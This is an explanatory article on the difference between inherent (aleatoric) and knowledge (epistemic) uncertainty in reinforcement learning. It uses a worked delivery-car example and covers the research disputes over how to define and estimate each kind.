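# Inherent risk in reinforcement learning: harm from chance and from events too complex to predict

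## What inherent risk is and how it differs from not knowing enough

Inherent risk, in reinforcement learning, is the possibility of harm or loss that remains even when a machine has the right probability for everything its actions can lead to. A delivery car may have an exact figure for how often pedestrians step out on a certain street and still hit one, because the figure isn't zero and nothing the car can detect shows when someone will step out. An inexperienced car can also hit someone because it has not yet learned what its actions do there. More training can remedy inexperience but not chance, so anyone who builds such a system, or has to judge one after an accident, needs to tell the two apart.

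### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for tasks that require a series of decisions. In the basic loop that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent acts on an environment, receives an observation, and uses it to choose its next action. A reward is a single number that measures how good an action was in the situation where the agent took it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The agent learns by changing its policy through trial and error so that its rewards improve.

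The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines it as $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ gives the reward for that transition. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

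The total reward of one run is the return (or, with the sign reversed, the total cost). Many algorithms count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The usual aim is the policy with the highest expected return,

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation averages over every run the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this aim risk-neutral, because it ignores how far single returns scatter around their average. A policy that earns 10 every time scores the same as a policy that earns 20 or nothing on the toss of a coin.

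*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists several sources of scatter in outcomes: random rewards, random transitions and the agent's own policy, which may choose actions partly at random. Random transitions matter most for accidents because the same action in the same state sometimes leads to disaster.

### A fair die and an unknown die

If you know a die is fair, the chance of a six on the next roll is one in six, and nobody can give a better answer, even after ten thousand practice rolls. With a die you have never seen, which may be loaded and whose faces you haven't counted, you might also answer one in six for lack of a better estimate, but here rolling the die helps. If the true chance is near one in six, the share of sixes after 600 rolls will typically be within about one and a half percentage points of it.

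With the fair die, you know the probabilities but not the outcome. This is inherent uncertainty, or *aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for die. It remains even when you have the exact probabilities, given what the agent can observe and compute. With the unknown die, you don't know the probabilities either. This is knowledge uncertainty, or *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data or a poor model. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses a single die to make the same distinction: a person could find out how many sides it has, but not which side a fair one will land on.

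A probability near one half doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate this in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day be very unsure of her estimate of 20% because she has little data for such days. The 50% chance is inherent uncertainty, while her doubt about the 20% estimate is knowledge uncertainty.

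The exact boundary between inherent risk and not knowing enough is disputed, because even a fair die would be predictable with complete measurements of the throw (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*).

### The street example

In an invented example, a delivery car has to pass a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian steps out from behind them on 1 pass in 1,000. The car must choose what to do before it can see whether anyone is there.

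| Choice | Time | Chance of hitting a pedestrian who steps out | Collision probability per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 1 minute | one half | 5 in 10,000 |
| Drive slowly | 2 minutes | one tenth | 1 in 10,000 |
| Refuse the trip | 30 minutes | none | 0 |

The last column is the chance that somebody appears times the chance that the car then fails to stop in time, which is 0.001 × ½ = 0.0005 for the fast car and 0.001 × 1/10 = 0.0001 for the slow one. Written as an MDP, the slow pass has three possible next states. With probability 0.999, nobody appears and the car gets through; with probability 0.0009, somebody appears and the car stops in time; with probability 0.0001, there is a collision. Even if all three numbers are exactly right in the car's model, 1 slow pass in 10,000 will still end in a collision.

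Inherent risk still depends on the choice of policy. Driving fast makes a collision five times as likely as driving slowly. Tossing a coin between the two gives a collision probability of 3 in 10,000, and refusing to drive reduces it to zero but loses half an hour. More data alone would not change any of these probabilities.

To see what data can do, suppose that braking tests have already established the half and the tenth, so that only the step-out rate is unknown. The car counts pedestrians and divides by the number of passes. If the passes are independent, the typical distance between this estimate and the true rate $p$ after $n$ passes, its standard error, is

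$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, this gives the following figures. The fourth column shows the range within two standard errors of the true rate, multiplied by one tenth.

| Passes | Expected step-outs | Standard error of the step-out rate | Likely range of the estimate for the slow car (collisions per 10,000 passes) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 0.0003 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1 |
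| 100,000 | 100 | about 0.0001 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 0.00003 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1 |

A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise, because the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives this rate as the best possible in coin tossing and many similar problems. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on agents that keep explicit beliefs about their environment, proves a matching bound for transition probabilities. Under a standard choice of starting belief, the variance of the agent's belief shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ in the number of visits, so the standard error, which is its square root, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The last column of the table does not change as the data grows.

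Early on, uncertainty from lack of knowledge can be more dangerous than inherent risk. The chance of making 1,000 passes without a pedestrian stepping out is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. A car that relied on that count alone would estimate the step-out rate at zero and drive fast from then on. After a million passes, this mistake is practically impossible. But a car that made those million passes slowly will still have hit about 100 people, and its next pass will be as dangerous as its first.

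An agent can learn to measure inherent uncertainty, but more data will not reduce it. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for environments with built-in randomness, treats this measurement as the central difficulty for an agent's learned model of its surroundings. The spread of the model's predictions should match the true spread of outcomes.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss an objection to this distinction, which they attribute chiefly to Bayesians, who express every kind of uncertainty as probability. The objection is that the source of its uncertainty makes no difference to an agent that has to act now. Suppose that, given what the car knows, it is equally likely to be on either of two streets: a quiet one where nobody ever steps out, and a busy one where somebody does on 2 passes in 1,000. The chance of a step-out on the next pass is then 1 in 1,000, just as on the original street, and the best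 action for that pass is the same too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the point for forced decisions but answer that many decisions aren't forced. An agent can decline, wait, or act in order to find out more. On the busy street, 3,000 passes in a row without anyone stepping out would happen only about once in 400 tries, so a few thousand cautious passes leave little doubt about which street it is. If the car already knows the rate is 1 in 1,000, the same caution still prevents collisions but teaches it nothing about the next pass.

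### Domain risk and exploration risk

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues turn this difference into two definitions. They start from an *outcome*, by which they mean any non-empty set of possible transitions that someone groups together, such as "all the collisions". Each transition has a utility $U$, the reward it brings plus the value of the state it leads to. An outcome $O$ is a **domain risk** if each transition $(s,a,s')$ in it satisfies

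$$U(s,a,s') \;<\; \max_{s'' :\, (s,a,s'') \notin O} U(s,a,s''),$$

where the maximum runs over the next states that the same action can lead to by a transition outside $O$. In words, every transition in the set could have turned out better from the same state and with the same action. Collisions on the street meet this condition, since the same slow pass might have ended with nobody hurt. The 30 minutes lost by refusing do not meet it. Refusal has one result, there is no luckier refusal, and so the delay is a plain cost.

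An **exploration risk** depends on both the agent and the environment. The definition uses a confidence function $K(s,a)$, running from 0 towards 1, with which the agent rates how well its model of the transitions and rewards fits that state and action. Given a confidence threshold $k$ and a utility threshold $u$, an outcome is an exploration risk if every transition in it is not yet well explored ($K(s,a) < k$) and undesirable ($U(s,a,s') < u$). The paper's example is an agent that falls into a hole. If the agent moves exactly as it intends, the fall is only an exploration risk, because the agent can learn where the hole is and walk around it. On a slippery floor, the fall can also be a domain risk.

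Only exploration risk shrinks with experience. Visits to a state raise $K$, and once $K$ reaches $k$, the outcome no longer counts as an exploration risk. Domain risk depends on which transitions the environment allows and their value, not on $K$, so more visits don't change it if those stay fixed. For a new car on the street, possible collisions are both kinds of risk. After enough passes they are no longer an exploration risk, but the car still hits people as often as before if it keeps driving the same way.

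These definitions help classify risks, but they don't establish that an agent is safe. Since $K$ is the agent's rating of its own knowledge, a badly designed car that happens to meet nobody in its first 1,000 passes could rate itself well informed. It would then have no exploration risk by definition, even though it was still ignorant. Domain risk is a yes-or-no property, so collision probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2 both qualify. A builder therefore also needs to know the probabilities.

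Villalobos-Arias and colleagues applied the scheme to 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and counted 178 separate risk factors. Ninety involved only knowledge uncertainty, and the other 88 also involved inherent uncertainty. They conclude that safer exploration could mitigate roughly half of the risks an agent faces, which leaves the other half partly a matter of chance. They also sorted the factors by frequency. They could not classify 35, and none of the rest had an average probability below 1% per relevant action. In the street example, the probability of a collision is far below 1% at both driving speeds. Success in those papers is therefore weak evidence about accidents as rare as this one, even though people often fear such accidents from self-driving cars.

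### How the idea developed

This concern predates most of reinforcement learning. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the expected reward of an MDP with its certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision maker would accept in exchange for the gamble. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, raised the concern in a field that mostly optimised averages, and called the expected value a potentially "treacherous" guide. In his example, reprinted by García and Fernández, one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ but can return as little as $44 + 2\gamma$, while another has an expected return of $310 + 2\gamma$ and never returns less. The usual criterion selects the first policy because its average is one point higher. Heger's algorithm instead looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. Mihatsch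 and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, judged that rule typically too restrictive, one of several disagreements about which risk measure an agent should optimise.

In 2015, García and Fernández classified work of this sort. They observe that many papers use "risk" to mean that even an optimal policy can do badly on some runs, and they link this to the environment's "inherent uncertainty". They divide worst-case criteria into those that address inherent uncertainty, including Heger's, and those that address "parameter uncertainty", where the designer does not know some of the MDP's numbers exactly. According to Gruber and colleagues, the words *aleatoric* and *epistemic* first described rival interpretations of probability, as a stable frequency or as a degree of belief, and machine learning adopted them only in the 2010s.

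## Chance, missing information and complexity: three reasons an event cannot be predicted

To predict the roll of a fair die, somebody would need complete measurements of the throw and a computer that finished the calculation before the die came to rest. So even an agent with the right probabilities can be uncertain of an outcome because nothing yet determines it, because the agent can't observe what determines it, or because the agent can't finish the calculation in time. All three are inherent uncertainty for the agent as it stands. They may also produce the same log of past outcomes, such as somebody stepping out on 1 pass in 1,000, but they have different remedies.

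### Physical chance and hidden facts

An atom with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour, and under standard quantum mechanics no earlier measurement of the atom can give a better prediction. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) contrasts this with a die roll, which is random only relative to a model that ignores the microscopic details of the throw. Nothing can remove physical chance, so an agent can only prefer actions whose results depend on it less. In traffic, hidden facts and complexity are probably more important sources of unpredictability than physical chance.

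When the delivery car chooses its speed, the pedestrian is either already standing behind a van or not. A neighbour at an upstairs window may be able to see her, but the car can't. Another million passes would not reveal whether she is there now, though an additional measurement might. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the general rule that more samples reduce knowledge uncertainty, while measuring more features per sample reduces inherent uncertainty.

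The rule about features holds on average, not case by case. Suppose that somebody stands behind the parked cars on 1 pass in 100, and that one in ten of those people steps out, which gives the usual 1 in 1,000. Shannon entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for an event with probability $p$ it is

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Without a view behind the cars, the uncertainty is 0.0114 bits per pass. A sensor that detects feet under the cars cuts the average by more than half, to 0.0047 bits, because the uncertainty is zero on the 99 passes in 100 where it finds no feet. On the remaining pass, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits, about forty times as high as without the sensor. *JUCAL* has a similar example about sales, in which the detail "Park Avenue Penthouse" moves the probability of a sale from near zero towards one half.

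With the new feature, the car must also learn how often people step out when it has detected their feet, and only 1 pass in 100 provides any evidence about that.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The logistic map is a standard small example of a process with no chance in it. It turns a number $x$ between 0 and 1 into the next number by the rule

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n).$$

Substituting $x_n = \sin^2\theta_n$ shows how a measurement error grows. Since $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2(2\theta)$, each step doubles the angle and any error in it. While the error in $x$ is small, each step multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 4, and on average it doubles too. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth.

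| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

One millionth doubled 20 times is about 1, the whole range of $x$. A forecast with a starting error of $\varepsilon$ therefore fails after roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. Measuring the starting value 1,000 times more finely adds only about 10 steps, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A forecast that starts at 0.300000001 is still within 0.001 of the true value after 20 steps, but after 30 it gives 0.342 where the true value is 0.950. Forecasting 100 steps ahead would require a starting value correct to about 30 decimal places and a computer that kept at least that many digits throughout.

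Chaos combines missing information and complexity. The rule is quick to run, but no practical measurement or number format carries enough digits to predict $x$ far ahead. From almost any start, though, the sequence spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, and an agent that can no longer predict $x$ can still use that figure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chaotic systems in general, that an observer who cannot predict the distant state may still learn a useful distribution over states.

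### Unpredictable for want of computing time

A pseudo-random generator is a purer case of complexity. It is a short deterministic program that stretches a seed of, say, 128 random bits into a string of a million bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. The string has a Shannon entropy of only 128 bits, because the seed determines every bit. But an observer who lacks the seed and can't try all $2^{128}$ possibilities can do almost no better than guess each bit. Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that account for the observer's computing time.

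Let $X$ be a random string of $n$ bits. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can, within $T(n)$ steps, draw a sample string and compute the probability they assign to any given string. The best program for $X$ is the one with the lowest total description length,

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to pin down the actual string once the program is in hand. The two quantities are the two parts of that minimum:

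$$S_T(X) = |P^{*}|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\big].$$

$H_T$ is the **time-bounded entropy**, the part of the data that stays unpredictable to the best program that can run in the time allowed. $S_T$ is the **epiplexity** (short for epistemic complexity), which measures how much structure an observer with the same time limit can learn. A string that is equally likely to be 0101… or 1010… scores low on both. A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity.

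Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudo-random generator with an $n$-bit output looks nearly the same as the coin tosses to any observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length). Its time-bounded entropy satisfies

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H_{\text{Poly}} \le n + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the small advantage that such an observer can have in telling the output from coin tosses. The epiplexity is at most $c + n\varepsilon$. So there is a great deal to be surprised by and next to nothing to learn. The seed would remove the uncertainty at once, and so would an astronomical amount of computing. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

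Finzi and colleagues used language models as the observers in their experiments. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell updates by a fixed rule based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained models on 100 million tokens of this data to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, which gives periodic behaviour, the models soon reached the best possible predictions. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces both recognisable moving patterns and apparent noise, the error kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computing power.

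These models failed on rule 30, but a program that applied the rule step by step would make no mistakes and would need 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. A second experiment, on rule 54, also suggests that whether an outcome is predictable depends on how much computation the predictor has time to do. Models that had to predict the last row directly learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts as their computing budget grew. Past a certain budget, models that worked through the intermediate rows did better than they did, with a much simpler program.

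Another of their tests combines hidden facts with complexity. The models were given a starting row of 32 cells with $h$ cells masked, and had to predict the row that rule 30 produces four steps later. Their total error settled at $h$ bits, the information removed by the mask, which no amount of computation can restore. But the computation needed to reach that error grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if a model had to try all $2^h$ ways of filling in the mask.

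The car may face both problems in a single camera frame. A shadow beside the van might reveal the pedestrian, but only if the program can interpret it before the car arrives. If that takes two seconds and the car arrives in one, the warning comes too late. A faster computer could prevent this collision, but another million passes with the same program and hardware would not.

### Crowds and people who react

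In a crowd, even the probabilities can be too much to compute. If ten pedestrians can each slow down, keep going or speed up every second, they have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint moves per second and about $7 \times 10^{23}$ joint courses over five seconds. Even with an exact model of how each person responds to the others, a car couldn't add up the probability of every course that ends in a collision. It would have to simulate a sample of them, and small samples often miss rare events. If the true collision probability is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 simulated futures will contain no collision about 90% of the time. More computing power allows a larger sample and so a better estimate of the probability, but it won't show which course the crowd will take.

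People also respond to the car, but the MDP in the street example has a fixed step-out rate. Suppose residents notice that delivery cars crawl past, and begin to step out on 6 passes in 1,000 instead of 1. The slow car's collision probability rises to 0.006 × 1/10, or 6 in 10,000, which is worse than the fast car's 5 in 10,000 before anybody reacted. A perfect record of the fast cars' passes would not have revealed this, because it contains no residents who had grown used to slow cars. To find out, the builder needs a model of how people adapt or a trial with slow cars. Prices react to a trader's orders in a similar way.

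Some opponents want to be unpredictable. If a striker knew the formula a goalkeeper used to choose which way to dive, the striker could always shoot the other way, so both players do best to choose partly at random. Neither can then work out the other's choice in advance, however much they know about past penalties.

### The dispute over "irreducible"

Researchers commonly define inherent uncertainty as the irreducible part and knowledge uncertainty as the reducible part. This fits the examples so far badly, because the uncertainty about the hidden pedestrian, rule 30 and the residents can in each case be reduced by one remedy but not by another. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an article on engineering risk, make the label depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model,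 and aleatory otherwise. The uncertainty about the hidden pedestrian is then aleatory to an engineer who has to work with the car's present camera and epistemic to a colleague who may add a sensor. Haußmann and colleagues accept that the label is relative for dice but not for radioactive decay, where the randomness is part of the physical theory.

Machine-learning researchers define aleatoric uncertainty (from chance) and epistemic uncertainty (from missing knowledge) in incompatible ways. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, collects seven schools of thought and tests some of them on a small example. In a street version of that example, a learner has narrowed its models down to two: the pedestrian will certainly step out, or she certainly won't. Researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement between the remaining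 models would call it the maximum possible. Those who count the remaining models would call it close to zero, since only two are left out of a continuum. Others measure it by distance from the training data, so they can't answer until they know how many similar cases the learner has seen.

Researchers also disagree about which uncertainty is inherent. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave errors, no matter how many data points are added. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, some researchers call this error aleatoric, because no straight line can remove it, and others call it epistemic, because a curve would. Haußmann and colleagues also call it epistemic. A builder who considers it aleatoric may dismiss it as chance when a better model would remove it.

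Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the pair of terms and start from the decision. Let $p_n(z)$ be the agent's beliefs about an unknown $z$ after $n$ observations, and let $\ell(a,z)$ be the loss from action $a$ when $z$ is the truth. The agent's uncertainty is the loss it expects from the action that looks best to it,

$$h[p_n] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}[\ell(a,z)].$$

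The irreducible part is the average value of $h$ after unlimited further data, and the reducible part is the difference between $h[p_n]$ and that average. To determine either part, one has to specify a loss function, a learning method and a policy for acquiring data.

The choice of loss function can change how much of the expected loss is reducible. Suppose again that the car is equally likely to be on the quiet street or the busy one, with step-outs on 0 or 2 passes in 1,000. For illustration, count a collision as 10,000 minutes of delay, and measure losses in minutes beyond a fast pass without a collision. The car's best choice is to drive slowly, with an expected loss of 1 + 0.001 × 1/10 × 10,000 = 2 minutes. If the street were known, the car would drive fast on the quiet one, with no loss, and slowly on the busy one, with an expected loss of 3 minutes. The average would be 1.5 minutes,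 so half a minute of the original 2 is reducible. If a collision counted as only 1,000 minutes, the car would do best to drive fast on either street. Its expected loss would be half a minute whether or not the street was known, and none of that would be reducible, because the information wouldn't change how the car drove.

Because nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues advise worrying less about the exact decomposition and estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help.

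### When more of the same data is useless

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) contains a proof about their third ingredient, the policy for acquiring data. In its example, somebody tosses a fair coin once, in secret, and records the result as $J$, either 0 or 1. There are two places to make observations. At place 0, each observation is a new fair toss, independent of $J$. At place 1, every observation equals $J$. All the training data come from place 0, and the learner has to predict an observation $Y_\star$ at place 1.

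The training data $D_n$ have the same distribution whether $J$ is 0 or 1. However many observations the learner collects, it therefore still gives $J$ even odds, and since $Y_\star$ equals $J$, it faces one full bit of uncertainty about the answer. None of that bit is aleatoric, because anyone who knew $J$ would have no uncertainty left. In symbols,

$$H(Y_\star \mid J, D_n) = 0, \qquad I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n) = 1 \text{ bit for every } n,$$

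where $I$, the mutual information, is the usual measure of knowledge uncertainty. Yet a single observation at place 1 reveals $J$ and brings the uncertainty to zero.

Some uncertainty is neither aleatoric nor removable by more training data, a result Young calls the non-partition theorem. So one cannot consistently define epistemic uncertainty as both the mutual-information term and whatever more training data removes. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more of the same data removes, and a mechanism-reducible part, which only data from a different source can remove.

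The result changes little if the learner gets a tiny share of its observations from place 1 instead of none. If a fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from place 1, the uncertainty left after $n$ observations is on average $(1-\eta)^n$ bits. With $\eta$ at 1 in 10,000, about 90% of the bit remains after 1,000 observations and 37% after 10,000. Young proves similar geometric bounds for a noisy version, in which $n$ observations remove almost none of the uncertainty unless $\eta$ is at least around $1/n$. In another of Young's constructions, extra data of the ordinary kind strictly increases the uncertainty. Young argues that taking "reducible" to mean reducible by some data or other abandons the usual definition, and that methods built on that definition rely on more data of the same kind.

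Reinforcement learning is especially prone to mistaking missing information for permanent uncertainty, because the agent's behaviour determines what data it gets. A car that always drives slowly past pedestrians collects plenty of data about passing slowly, but none about how often it would stop in time at higher speed. Its uncertainty about fast driving may look permanent from its own records, even though a few hours on a test track with a dummy pedestrian would remove most of it.

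### Keeping the distinction usable

Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but would not abandon them. They think the terms still convey the rough aim of a method and help in choosing training data, as long as authors say exactly what they mean by them. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR Blogposts essay, recommends looking at the sources of an uncertainty and the task in hand before arguing over its label.

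One reason engineers distinguish chance from missing information is to decide which data to collect. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with data on the parameters that most affect a structure's probability of failure. The wind load on a building, for example, is random, but each year of records improves engineers' wind statistics. Making the distinction takes work, however. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee insists on it throughout its earthquake-hazard guidance. According to *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies Press review of that guidance, much if not most of the effort in an earthquake-hazard study can be expected to go into handling uncertainty.

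The distinction between inherent and knowledge uncertainty can guide the builder of a learning agent once the builder has stated which sensors the agent has, how much time it has to compute, and where its data come from. Suppose the delivery car has a forward camera, a tenth of a second per decision, and data from slow passes on weekdays. If it has already learned how often people step out on these passes, the remaining uncertainty about who will step out on the next one is inherent, and the builder should plan for it instead of collecting more weekday passes. Uncertainty about whether more people step out on Saturdays is knowledge uncertainty, but resolving it requires Saturday passes or other evidence about Saturdays.

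The company also chooses the car's specification. By fitting a cheap camera, it could turn a preventable collision into one that the car could not have predicted. Anyone judging the accident has to ask whether the specification was reasonable, as well as whether the car performed as well as it could within it.

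## Testing whether more learning would remove the uncertainty

Once a builder has chosen the delivery car's sensors, computing time and data source, some of the car's uncertainty may still come from having seen too little data. If the car keeps an explicit belief about the step-out rate, the builder can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much. If the car's beliefs are stored in the weights of a neural network, the builder has to rely on estimates, which can be poor. Before training anything, the builder can also check how much a controller would gain from knowing the disturbances in advance and whether anything in the data predicts them.

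### Splitting variance and entropy

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown numbers in the agent's model, such as the step-out rate, and let $Y$ be the outcome it has to predict. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about $Y$ in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{inherent}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta])}_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

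The inherent term is the average scatter that would remain if the agent knew $\theta$. The knowledge term measures how much the agent's forecast varies across plausible values of $\theta$.

Suppose the car starts out treating every step-out rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then makes 998 passes without seeing anyone step out. By Bayes' rule, its belief about the rate $p$ is a Beta(1, 999) distribution, with density $999(1-p)^{998}$. Its mean happens to equal the true rate, 1 in 1,000, but the car still assigns a 5% probability to rates above 3 in 1,000.

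Let $Y$ be 1 if somebody steps out on the next pass and 0 otherwise. The total variance of $Y$ is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The variance of the belief about $p$ is 0.000000998, so knowledge uncertainty makes up about 0.1% of the total. The variance of the number of step-outs in the next $n$ passes is the sum of an inherent term, $n\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, and a knowledge term, $n^2\operatorname{Var}(p)$.

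| Passes ahead | Inherent variance | Knowledge variance | Knowledge share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000998 | 0.000000998 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.98 | 99.8 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 998 | 998,000 | 99.9% |

Over 10,000 passes, knowledge uncertainty accounts for 99.8 of a total variance of 109.8. Its share is large because lucky and unlucky passes partly cancel out, while an error in the estimated step-out rate shifts the prediction for every pass in the same direction. For a Beta($a$, $b$) belief, the knowledge share of the variance over $n$ passes is $n/(n+a+b)$, so whether the car's uncertainty is mostly chance depends on the number of passes. It is nearly all chance for a pedestrian who meets the car once, but nearly all lack of knowledge for a company that has to insure a fleet, and more data would reduce the company's uncertainty. After another million passes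 with 1,000 step-outs, the knowledge variance for the next 10,000 passes would fall from 99.8 to 0.1, while the inherent variance would stay at about 10.

Entropy splits in a similar way:

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(Y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{inherent}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

The mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$ is the number of bits that the outcome is expected to reveal about $\theta$. For a single pass under the same Beta(1, 999) belief, the total of 0.0114 bits consists of 0.0108 bits of inherent uncertainty and 0.0006 bits of knowledge uncertainty. The knowledge share is about 5%, about fifty times the share by variance, because entropy is much more sensitive than variance to being wrong about a rare event by a factor of two or three. *EUBRL* gives a single formula for both measures, which applies a measure of uncertainty to the averaged prediction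 and then subtracts the average of that measure over the individual models. A percentage of knowledge uncertainty means little unless its author names the measure.

### Estimating the two parts in a neural network

A neural network has no Beta distribution, so the builder usually trains several networks that all fit the training data and treats them as a sample of plausible values of $\theta$. Suppose three networks forecast 5, 10 and 15 step-outs in 10,000 passes, and each predicts a chance variance equal to its forecast. The average of the predicted variances, 10, estimates the inherent part, and the variance of the three forecasts, about 16.7, estimates the knowledge part. If all three networks made the same mistake, their forecasts would agree and the knowledge estimate would be zero.

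In *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used networks that keep a probability distribution over their weights and take an extra random input, the latent variable, which stands for unmeasured influences. On the street, it could stand for whoever is behind the van. Varying the latent variable while holding the weights fixed shows the inherent uncertainty. Varying the weights as well shows the total uncertainty, and subtracting the first entropy from the second estimates knowledge uncertainty. In a toy problem with 750 data points crowded into three regions, this difference was largest in the gaps between the regions, as it should be. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) credits Depeweg's group with introducing the entropy split for Bayesian methods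 and notes that it was later used with many other methods.

Depeweg and colleagues then used a similar split to choose policies from the logs of working systems such as turbines. Their criterion penalises only the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge and deliberately ignores risk from chance. The aim is to keep a policy's real average cost close to the predicted one. A builder who used this criterion alone for the delivery car could get a policy that still hits people, even though the model predicted how often it would.

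Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the variance split to the return. Their networks learn the whole distribution of returns as a list of quantiles $y_1, \dots, y_N$, from the worst runs to the best. With two networks A and B, drawn approximately from the distribution of plausible weights, the estimates are

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{knowledge}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A-y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{inherent}} = \operatorname{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\,y_i^B\big).$$

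If A's quantiles are 0, 2 and 4 and B's are 2, 4 and 6, the networks predict the same spread of returns but different levels. The knowledge estimate is 2, and the inherent estimate, which is the covariance of the two sets of quantiles, is about 2.7. In situations that were rare in training, the variance of one network's quantiles would count the scatter of its errors as chance. There is no reason for the errors of two independently drawn networks to be correlated, so on average they drop out of the covariance.

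Clements and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a cliff. The path along the ledge had an average return of 4.8, but there was a 5% chance that a gust of wind would knock the agent off. The safe path always returned 4. Agents with a penalty on inherent uncertainty learned to take the safe path. Over 30 training runs, agents using the covariance estimate found it sooner and fell less often than those using the single-network variance. But a 5% gust is easier to learn about than a collision on 1 pass in 10,000. Clements and colleagues also point out that the knowledge term covers only one step ahead, not the whole return, because their agent learns from its own estimate of the next state's value. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) still describes this split as a concrete recipe for ensembles of such agents.

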